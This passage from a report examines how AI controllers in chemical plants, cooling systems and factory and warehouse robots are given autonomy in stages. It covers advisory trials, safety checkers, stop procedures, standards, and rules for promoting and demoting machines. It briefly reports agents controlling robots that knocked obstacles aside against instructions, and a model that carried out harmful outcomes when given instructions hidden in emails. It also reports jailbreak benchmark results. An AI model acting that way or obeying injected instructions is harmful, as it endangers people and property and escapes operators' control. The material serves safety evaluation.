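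The review included an advisory stage in which operators typed the AI's proposed valve settings into the control system, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which interviews the plant's staff. The column was therefore running on settings the AI proposed before the AI was allowed to control the valves directly. Yokogawa doesn't say how long this stage lasted or how often operators rejected a setting.

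The team then connected the software directly to the valves. They left the existing safety interlocks in place and agreed in advance what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The AI ran the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the product was good enough to ship. Yokogawa reports that people basically only had to monitor it. In interviews, staff said that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A count of interventions would not include these calls, even though each one shows that an experienced operator doubted the AI.

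The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 the new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and kept operation stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. According to Chai, the system had been in full operation for three years by July 2026.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model was replaced at the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. A statement published alongside the staff interviews says that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022. Chai lists zero model changes but also says that the model learned new process dynamics after a modification. If a new version took over, its record began in April and does not include the 35 days, which belong to the earlier version.

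### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated AI controllers of the same type at Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They run the unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says that engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and then introduced them section by section in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. According to the vendor's initial figures, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, and operators intervened by hand much less. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't mention a period in which operators carried out the AI's advice, so the phases may have expanded the share of the plant under AI control rather than the AI's degree of authority.

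The five sets of savings rest on quite different comparisons:

| Case | Who or what applied the settings | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | Periods with the recommendations off | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | AI | The sites' past efficiency | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling |
| Two buildings, 2022 | AI | Alternate days under the old controller, matched for weather and demand | 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy |
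| Yokkaichi, 2023 | AI | Earlier manual control | 40% of steam |
| Fadhili, 2025 | AI | Not stated | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |

The savings in the most careful comparison were much smaller than in the other two cooling cases. The method explains only part of the difference, because Luo and colleagues report that engineers had tuned the old controllers before the test, which made them harder to beat. Still, a plant manager who wants a realistic estimate should probably start from the 9% and 13%.

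### What an acceptance rate measures

The obvious statistic from an advisory stage is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that operators carry out unchanged. It is a reasonable measure of whether operators find the advice usable, and a sudden drop may mean that a sensor has failed or the plant has changed. It is a much weaker measure of whether the machine is ready to act alone, and it can also be high because operators accept recommendations without checking them.

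A hypothetical cooling model makes 1,000 recommendations. Operators reject 100 and accept 900, of which 9 (1%) lead to a temperature alarm. If the model had controlled the plant itself, all 1,000 settings would have gone into effect. The overall alarm rate would then have been between 0.9%, if none of the rejected settings caused an alarm, and 10.9%, if all of them did. Engineers cannot use the log to narrow this range, because the operators rejected the settings they thought were most dangerous, so those were never tried. Even this range assumes that the accepted settings would have turned out equally well without an operator following them up.

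The operators may also have been wrong to reject some of the advice. Staff at Yokkaichi say that the AI sometimes made moves that people would never think of, and that they could learn from watching it. A cautious operator could easily have refused those moves in the advisory stage, and each refusal would have lowered the acceptance rate. A model that recommends only what the operator was about to do anyway can reach 100% acceptance without saving anything. Logging a short reason with each rejection helps, because "unsafe", "no time" and "that sensor is broken" call for different responses.

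When operators accept advice, they also change the data used to evaluate it. Google's operators learned better practices from the recommendations and presumably kept using some of those practices when the recommendations were off. If so, comparing days with and without advice would understate the system's contribution, because the operators would also have done better on the days without it. Comparing with older records avoids this problem but reintroduces differences in weather, equipment and demand.

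If engineers retrain the model on the plant's logs, rejections also limit what it can learn. Luo and colleagues had an extreme form of this problem because their old controller followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged throughout the records. Models trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other readings alone. Their average error still looked good, but they were useless for choosing settings. An operator who always refuses to run the chilled water warmer would leave the same kind of gap in the logs.

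The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy with what experts expected. They fixed it partly by training only on data from periods when the AI had been in control, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much. The AI's data were more varied, partly because about one action in twenty was an experiment with a promising but uncertain setting. An advisory trial could get some of this variety if operators agreed in advance to carry out a random sample of recommendations within a range they considered safe. They would then learn the results of some advice they would normally refuse.

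Slow manual work distorts the record further. A model that updates every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day, but operators who carry out one every half hour test only 48 of them. A setting chosen for two o'clock may waste energy at twenty past, when the sun has reached the building. Someone reading the log may then blame the model for waste caused by a delay that closed-loop control would remove. Delay can also make a model look better than it is. A controller that swings between high and low settings every few minutes, as Ali and colleagues' hotel software did on some units, may look steady when a person applies only every sixth setting.

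Some actions can't be tested through an operator. According to the Yokkaichi staff, a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, but the AI can. When operators typed in the AI's settings, they were probably testing a slower version of the controller that later ran the column, one that adjusted one valve at a time.

### When decisions come too fast for review

These distortions are a reason to shorten or skip the advisory stage when people cannot keep up, either because there are too many decisions or because each must be made too quickly. The system of Luo and colleagues chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, or as many as 3,456 a day. An operator could sensibly review any one of them but not all of them. Reviewing a sample, or approving a permitted range instead of each value, would keep some human judgement in the process. A controller that corrects a valve every second, or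 one that brakes a forklift, leaves no time to review even one decision. Such actions can have no useful advisory stage, so the first real test after shadow operation has to be closed-loop control within very narrow limits.

*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller by Lazic and colleagues that adjusted fan speeds and water flow to cool a large commercial data centre. It began with little or no knowledge of how the site behaved and learned by making small random changes. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) explains that these changes stayed within a limited range for each control, and that the controller could run the cooling safely and effectively after only a few hours.

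The result depends on how well cooling tolerates errors. Air and water take time to warm up, so there is usually time to bring back the old controller before the servers overheat, and one bad setting does little harm. In a process where a single wrong valve movement can release a toxic gas, taking over afterwards is too late. A short advisory stage is acceptable there only if something else, such as an independent safety controller, can block the movement.

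A system can also have different levels of autonomy for fast and slow decisions in the same plant. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and their rotation order could change only every few weeks. The researchers used hand-written rules for the number of chillers and left the order out of the experiment. Slow decisions like these are well suited to recommendations, because operators have time to consider them and the system needs a long time to gather evidence. The same system could keep recommending which chillers to run while it sets the water temperature itself.

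Operators' rejections can reveal rules that nobody wrote down, so skipping the advisory stage entirely removes a way to find them. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. They found that a facility manager could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list all such situations in advance. Some of the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the team had to work out with Trane which ones were necessary. An advisory stage exposes such problems while an operator is still entering the settings by hand. It could reasonably end when rejections no longer reveal new rules, however many weeks that takes. The stage also gives operators time to get used to the AI before they have to supervise it. Operators at Yokkaichi still phoned to ask whether they could turn the AI off, even though they had already entered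 its settings themselves.

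## First actions under limits: factory and warehouse robots

A robot arm that picks parts out of a bin corrects its movement too often for anyone to approve each correction. When such a robot first acts on its own, the people responsible for it set narrow operating limits, add equipment that enforces them regardless of what the robot's software computes, and plan how the robot should stop partway through a task.

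### Limits on speed, force, area and task

Slowing a robot down makes it much less dangerous, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has long capped an arm's speed at 250 millimetres a second while a technician stands beside it to program it. At that speed, an arm that normally moves at one metre a second carries a sixteenth of its usual energy, and the technician has time to step back.

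Force limits matter where the robot may touch someone. ISO guidance from 2016 sets the limit at 140 newtons for a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons for the face. An area limit keeps the robot out of certain places. For a two-legged robot, the area closed to people has to include the floor it could fall onto. A task limit might allow the robot to pick only one kind of bracket from one bin.

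Where engineers enforce a limit matters as much as its value. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave AI models written rules that a robot could lift at most 10 kilograms per arm, had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and could not lift anything heavier. A model given these limits can still misjudge a box's weight from a picture. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure the weight once the arm has raised the box a centimetre, and a few lines of ordinary code can then make the arm put the box down if it is too heavy.

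Written instructions alone seem to be a weak limit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes tests in which AI coding agents controlled robots without safeguards. In most attempts, the agents knocked obstacles aside despite instructions to avoid them. If the only measure is whether the pot reached the burner, a robot that shoves something off the table on its way to the stove still gets a full score.

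### A simple checker for a complex controller

A learned controller may be a neural network with billions of parameters, and engineers can't work out in advance what it will do in every situation, but they can pair it with a controller simple enough to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller, often called the doer, normally runs the machine. A simple, thoroughly tested fallback can bring the machine to safety but may do the job slowly or not at all. A checker examines each action the doer proposes and switches control to the fallback if the action would exceed safe limits. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

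An action goes too far if the fallback could no longer rescue the machine afterwards. For the hypothetical forklift, suppose the fallback is to brake in a straight line. Let v be the forklift's speed after the proposed action, τ the delay before the brakes begin to work, b the rate at which they slow it, m a margin for measurement error, and d the distance that would remain to the nearest obstacle. The checker allows the action only if

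vτ + v²/(2b) + m ≤ d.

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.3 metres, the forklift needs 1.7 metres to stop. If braking that hard would topple a tall load, the braking rate might have to be 1 metre per second squared, which raises the distance to 2.7 metres. As long as the checker lets through only actions that pass, the forklift can always stop in time, however bad the doer's plans are. Engineers therefore have to verify one inequality and a set of brakes instead of the whole network.

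This guarantee holds only if the obstacle stays still and the measurements are right. A checker that uses the same camera as the doer will get the same bad measurements if the lens is dirty. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in half a second, so the margin has to grow with the time since the system last located them. If engineers make the margins too wide, the machine will stop so often that staff will be tempted to bypass the checker.

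Many dangers also can't be expressed as a formula. A distance check can stop an arm before it hits a person, but it can't detect that the arm is pouring bleach into a drinking cup. Developers are therefore trying a second kind of checker that judges the meaning of an action. *LEASH* (2026) adds such safety gates and a common safety policy to robots controlled by general AI models. Its benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The additions made all the planners safer, across six leading AI models and two commercial robot models, without reducing task success. But a checker that relies on a large model is too complex to verify, so it can supplement the distance and force checks but not replace them.

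Another advantage of the simple checks is that they take no instructions in words, so wording that gets past the model has no effect on a force limit in a separate controller. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes tests of coding agents controlling a robot arm, with malicious users and instructions hidden in emails. On a physical arm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks, each tried once.

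### Why stopping can be dangerous

The fallback has to bring the machine to a safe state, where it can wait without endangering anyone. For a bolted-down arm with an empty gripper, standing still is usually enough. But Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own. A vacuum gripper that loses power drops the sheet of steel it is holding. A forklift that brakes hard with a raised pallet may tip over. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a bench keeps the hand trapped.

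Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it the same way but leaves the power on. A fixed arm can often use any of these, since its brakes hold it up. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over with whatever it is carrying, and it may weigh as much as an adult. Category 2 keeps it upright but relies on the balancing software, which may be the part that failed. The robot could instead put its load down, lower itself into a stable crouch and then cut the power. This takes several seconds, so people have to be further away to begin with. A driverless truck has a similar problem on a motorway, where stopping in the lane is itself a hazard.

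Eide and Holt propose that a robot handle any exception in a fixed order: secure what it holds, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait. This order suits a robot that has lost track of its task, but in an imminent collision the robot has to stop or back away before it does anything about the load. A site therefore needs at least two procedures and a clear rule for which takes priority.

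Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a hazard from a withdrawal of permission. If a manager demotes a robot in the middle of a lift, nothing dangerous has happened yet, and the best response may be to finish lowering the load. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exits for each action, test them by withdrawing permission at random moments, and record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. Random timing is useful because in demonstrations people tend to stop the robot at a convenient point between picks, when its hand is empty.

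### From a fenced cell to a shared floor

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and the second covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpieces and the surroundings. The arrangements it covers form a natural sequence for a robot without a track record, in which the site starts with a fence and removes it later, though the standard doesn't require this.

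| Arrangement | When a person comes close | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | Opening the gate stops the robot | The fence and the switch on the gate |
| Open cell with a laser scanner | Crossing the boundary stops the robot | The scanner, and a stop quick enough for the distance |
| Shared floor, monitored distance | The robot slows down and stops before contact | Continuous measurement of where people are |
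| Shared floor, limited force | Contact can happen, but within the force limits | The force limit, and a tool and load without sharp edges |

In a fenced cell, a bad decision by the learned controller can break parts but is unlikely to injure anyone. Each later arrangement depends more on sensors and on the robot's own behaviour. For a shared floor with monitored distance, engineers extend the forklift's calculation to include the person's movement:

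S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C.

Here S is the smallest permitted distance, v_h the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, d_s the distance it travels while braking, and C an allowance for sensor error and the person's outstretched arm. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot arm that moves at 1 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. The person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3 before the arm stops, so the smallest permitted distance is 1.1 metres plus the allowance. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres a second and stops in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.36 metres plus the allowance. Because a slower robot can work closer to people, a robot on a shared floor usually slows in steps as someone approaches.

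The 2025 edition incorporates the earlier guidance on contact forces and treats collaboration as a property of the installation, not of the robot. An arm sold as safe to work beside may be harmless when it holds a foam block but dangerous when it holds a metal bracket, because the bracket's edge concentrates the same force on a small area of skin.

Robots that balance actively don't yet have a finished standard. Eide and Holt list ISO 25785-1, which is meant to cover them, as a committee draft in September 2026, so it still has to go through a wider ballot of national standards bodies before ISO can publish it. Until then, companies that install two-legged robots have to use general machine safety rules and a robot standard written with fixed arms in mind to show that their robots are safe, and the simplest way to do that is to keep people out of the robot's area. Eide and Holt also note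 that ISO's robot standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises an instruction it should refuse.

Some AI models can now detect people and stop a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to a second model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted it only once the area was clear. This is useful as an extra layer of protection, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company also tells users not to apply its robot models to safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause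 injury or property damage. Taken literally, that covers much of a factory floor. A site that uses the model therefore needs a separate, certified system to keep people safe.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will make that separation more attractive when it replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess a machine if its safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves. A company that lets a learned model decide when to stop for people may therefore face an outside assessment that it could avoid by giving the job to a conventional scanner and checker. Lawyers can still dispute whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold, since it arguably no longer evolves.

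The regulation also limits a machine with this kind of behaviour to a defined task and a defined space. Its software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. These records would also help a site argue for giving a machine more autonomy. Anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. A warehouse that removed the fence around a robot sold for use in a fenced cell could take on these duties.

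### Humanoids in warehouses and car plants

Most working robots are still conventional arms that repeat one task. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 5 million are in use. Makers shipped around 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and a forecast puts this year's figure at about 82,000.

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest commercial records. It began paid work in June 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia that the logistics company GXO runs, where it carries plastic totes from mobile shelves to a conveyor. Agility reported in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, an average of about 190 a calendar day, which a person could probably carry in a morning. During this period, people stayed out of Digit's work area while it was moving, so the record provides a lot of evidence about how well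 it handles totes but very little about how it behaves around people.

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots from the company Figure took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour. Agility and Figure both sell robots and counted their own results, and neither total shows how often a person had to step in.

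The newest car-plant trial used Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movement. Parada (2026) announced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took loose metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

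The partners call the trial a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The uncertainty in the success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to almost 100% with 24 successes in 25 attempts, but from about 94% to 97.5% with 480 in 500.

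The 96% also applies to one prepared task. Apptronik's chief executive says that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real line, according to the technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). In the laboratory, the same model succeeded in 100% of attempts to pick up pastries with tongs, 52% of attempts to sweep rubbish into a dustpan and only 40% of attempts to fold trousers. Its predecessor's scores for picking things up ranged from 45.7% (from the floor) to 76.3% (from a shelf), according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Mercedes-Benz can therefore treat the 96% as evidence of how well the robot handles brackets in this kind of bin, but not of how well it would do other jobs on the line.

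### What 96% means over a shift

Suppose the robot picks 60 brackets an hour, a little slower than Figure's average at BMW, and the 96% applies to each pick. In an eight-hour shift it makes 480 picks and fails at about 19 of them, or one every 25 minutes. At a 99% success rate it would fail about five times a shift, and at 99.9% about once every two shifts. If failures are independent, a robot with the 96% rate would fill a ten-bracket container without any failure only 66% of the time.

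A worker who needs two minutes to deal with each failure, including the walk, spends 38 minutes of the shift on one robot. With ten robots, the worker gets a call every two and a half minutes and has hardly any time for anything else. If the robot is fenced in, it must also stand still while the worker is inside. At five minutes per visit, the robot loses about 95 minutes, a fifth of its shift. Raising the success rate from 96% to 99% can therefore matter more to the business case than any gain in speed.

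If the robot retried every failed pick and the retry also succeeded 96% of the time, fewer than one pick per shift would need a person. Real retries would probably succeed less often, since brackets that have hooked together would still be hooked.

Failures are more serious when nobody notices them, such as when a wrong bracket reaches the worker who fits it to the car. The robot's own report is not yet a reliable check. Hansen and Xu report that in 57.4% of cases in Google DeepMind's July tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached. Mercedes-Benz could weigh each full container or photograph it for a separate program to inspect. Either check would also provide an independent count for the robot's track record.

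### The ASIMOV safety tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure whether AI models understand physical danger. For the 2025 version, Jindal and colleagues turned hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. They also generated 164 pictures, each paired with a limit on what a robot could do. A model had to point at the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle, and any point inside an unsuitable object counted as a violation. The models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The models made most errors about what a particular gripper could hold.

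The three strongest models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were far less accurate on video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a forklift moving at 2 metres a second to travel 1.5 metres.

These results come from models available in September 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) soon reported that its planning model kept to physical limits better when it reasoned before answering. The 30% figure comes from a test in which models pointed at objects in pictures, so it shows less than some later uses of it suggest. Eide and Holt cite it as evidence that models fail to refuse requests beyond their authority, such as a care home resident asking a robot for insulin, but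 a model that misjudges a gripper's limits may still refuse to hand out medicine.

Newer tests are more like the insulin case. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people.

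In November Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones. The general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score is Argon's, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Even at a 99.5% resistance rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

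The main published safety result for Gemini Robotics 2.5 concerns a method that adjusts the robot's movement around hazards as it works. 智东西 reports that the method raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without a starting rate, a 43% improvement could mean a rise from 35% to 50% or from 65% to 93%, and a factory manager would treat those two robots differently.

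Together, these tests still leave out most of what a site needs to know. Eide and Holt list sensor errors, imprecise motors, disturbances that build on one another and shifts of many hours among the things that ASIMOV does not capture. *LEASH* found a gap between simulation and the physical robot when people were present, which is the condition that matters most before a site removes a fence. Tests of a model's judgement also cannot predict purely mechanical problems. Figure reported that the forearm was the part of its humanoid that failed most often at BMW.

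Benchmarks can still test how a robot handles events that are too dangerous to wait for on site. A warehouse can't collect 300 real cases of someone reaching under a descending load, but a test can include 300 simated ones. A poor result is a good reason to keep the robot behind its fence, while a good one justifies starting a supervised trial at the site, with the checker and the safe state already in place. The hours logged in that trial can then show how the robot copes with the site's bins, floor and staff.

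## Rules for promotion and demotion

People with different interests can read the log of a supervised trial differently. A manager who is short of drivers may see 300 quiet hours where a safety officer sees two near misses. A site can avoid much of this disagreement by writing its rule before the trial starts. The rule should state exactly what the site would promote, what evidence it requires, who signs, what triggers a demotion and how the machine can regain its authority.

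### What a promotion covers

A forklift's overall record is too broad a basis for promotion because it can hide a high failure rate on one task. Suppose a forklift has set 5,000 pallets on the floor with 5 failures and put 40 on the top shelf with 4 failures. Its overall failure rate is below 0.2%, but its failure rate on the top shelf is 10%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents, recommends promoting one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each. The guide also ties each record to one version of the model and the software around it, so promotion has to be reconsidered after an update to either. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) similarly classifies hospital software by task and action within one workflow.

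The log has to include proposals that people rejected or abandoned, because a log of completed actions leaves out many of the machine's worst proposals. It also has to separate safe successes from unsafe ones, which a completion rate counts alike, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a rise in proposals approved unchanged as a reason against promotion if people also undo more of the results.

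### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives one of the most explicit promotion rules. The rule is designed for software agents that learn how a professional works, and each skill has its own place on a four-step ladder.

| State | What the agent does | What the person does | Nearest stage for a physical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Watches people work, with no output | Guides what it infers | Observing |
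| L0 | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft | Recommending |
| L1 | Prepares outputs for execution | Approves each one before it takes effect | Acting on approval |
| L2 | Carries out the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions | Acting under supervision, or alone |

The move to L0 needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on a formula. Let W be a window of N consecutive outputs and ρ(W) the share of them that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if:

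- the correction rate has fallen, so that ρ in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the remaining rate is low, so that ρ ≤ τ_corr, a limit set in advance;
- a large enough share of the outputs reaches a minimum quality score, if a validated scoring method exists;
- a person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

The formula might work as follows when the forklift places pallets on a shelf, with windows of 200 placements. The operator corrects 14 placements in the first window, then 9, 7 and 3 in the next three. The correction rate therefore falls from 7% to 1.5%, below a limit of 2%. The quality rule requires 95% of pallets to be within 3 centimetres of their target, and 193 of the last 200 (96.5%) were. The warehouse manager can now decide whether to sign off on the promotion.

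The weakest part of the formula is its requirement that the correction rate fall. A forklift that needed no corrections in either window would not meet it, because its rate stayed at zero. A forklift whose true correction rate stays at 3% would meet it by chance about 44% of the time, because the newer window of 200 would contain fewer corrections than the older one. The limit on the remaining rate is more useful, although a low rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. The formula also gives every correction the same weight, so a pallet 4 centimetres out of place counts as much as one that the forklift has pushed off the far side of the rack.

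Weber and Taneja's pilot tested only the quality scores. In each condition, a language model answered 40 to 60 prompts and another language model marked the answers. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different method of producing answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot did not promote or demote any skill, and the paper leaves most of the thresholds for users to choose.

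### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Severity has a larger role in Levels of Earned Autonomy, the part of the ARC proposal that governs what a robot may do on site. Eide and Holt call each permission a grant and describe it along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or set limits) | No robot can currently qualify for A5 |
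| Human contact | C0 (none) to C3 (clinical procedures) | Physical assistance stops at A2, with live supervision; clinical procedures stop at A1 |
| Environment | E0 (controlled industrial), E1 (certified institution), E2 (private home) | Evidence from a lower class does not count in a higher one |
| Learning | LM0 (frozen) to LM3 (learning shared across a fleet) | Frozen software and controlled updates stop at A4, learning on site at A3, fleet learning usually at A2 |
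| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended or revoked | Depends on current performance |

No track record can lift these caps. A robot that helps patients out of bed stays at A2, where a person supervises each task, no matter how many transfers it has completed without fault. Robots that learn on site are capped because after a month they may behave quite differently from when they were assessed. Unless each site controls which updates it takes, the cap is even lower for fleet learning, because an event in one building can change how a robot behaves in another.

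The environment rule makes sense for evidence about how a robot behaves around people, but it discards other evidence that would still be useful. A year without a motor failure in a warehouse is some evidence that the same motor will be reliable in a hospital. A site could reasonably carry over evidence about components and collect new evidence on everything that involves people. Failures should always carry over, so a robot that crushed boxes in a warehouse should not start with a clean record in a care home.

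Eide and Holt's worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. An independent assessment gives it a weighted average of 857 out of 1,000, but its score for coping with unfamiliar situations is 720, below an illustrative minimum of 750. The robot therefore gets only a conditional pass, because a good average can't make up for the weak score. It begins with a provisional grant at A2. To earn A3, at which it would carry out its rounds with much less supervision, it needs:

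- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that were due to its own behaviour;
- at least 98% fallback integrity, a measure of whether it follows its set procedure when something goes wrong;
- no unresolved near miss or injury.

The 400 supervised hours take 50 days at eight hours a day. The intervention limit allows one intervention in that time. After a second, the robot has to reach 800 hours in total without a third. Fallback integrity is also demanding, because getting out of trouble by luck doesn't count as following the procedure. If it is measured as a simple percentage of the times the robot gets into trouble, a robot with fewer than 50 such events misses the requirement with a single lapse.

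Eide and Holt call these numbers proposals rather than empirically validated optima, and hope that a Nordic research programme on care robots will supply data to calibrate them. No one has validated the thresholds of either this scheme or the Digital Apprentice in the field. The proposal doesn't answer the statistical question of whether 400 hours is enough for a care home. Public comments on the draft were due by 30 November 2026.

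### Why demotion doesn't wait for a signature

In both schemes, a person must authorise a promotion, but demotion is automatic. The Digital Apprentice loses a level on a skill when its correction rate passes a set limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar. Under Levels of Earned Autonomy, a robot that no longer meets its conditions drops one level. A near miss or minor injury suspends its grant, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

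The main reason for this asymmetry is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a machine has become unsafe, H the expected cost of leaving an unsafe machine at its present stage, and D the cost of demoting a sound one. Demotion is the cheaper choice if

p > D/(H + D).

Suppose a needless demotion costs a warehouse $500 in slower work, while leaving a faulty forklift at its current level of autonomy would cost $50,000 on average. The warehouse should then demote the forklift once the probability of a fault passes about 1%. Software can do this immediately, even if an engineer may need days to find out whether there is a fault.

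A promotion can wait a day for someone to review it. The person who signs may know something that isn't in the log, such as that forty temporary workers start on Monday, and the signature establishes who is responsible for the decision. Levels of Earned Autonomy assigns approval to the site's operator and a named responsible person. Automatic promotion is tolerable where mistakes do little harm, as with the hotel cooling software that could become active after five hours.

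*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, makes the asymmetry between promotion and demotion even stronger. Promotion takes at least three working cycles at the lowest tier, five at the second and eight at the third, but any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. The demotion rule is a good one for warehouses too, because a packer who sees a forklift take a corner too tightly has no reason to wait for the monthly error rate.

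Automatic demotion still needs protection against bad measurements. If a rule tied a robot permanently to its worst reading, a few sensor faults would eventually take away all its authority. If each reading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being falsely low, the chance of at least one false low reading is 63% after 1,000 readings and over 99% after 5,000. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) therefore sets a single bad reading aside until a second reading or a check of its origin confirms it. Collisions, excessive force, sudden exits from the permitted area and the severe loss of one ability, such as recognising people, reduce the robot's authority immediately.

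Eide and Holt are less convincing on gradual change in the surroundings. If conditions drift away from those in the original assessment, they call for a new assessment but not for less authority, because the robot itself has not got worse. But a forklift promoted in July may be driving on damp concrete by November, and it could injure someone before the new assessment is finished. Demoting it in the meantime would be safer.

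### When the demotion is the hazard

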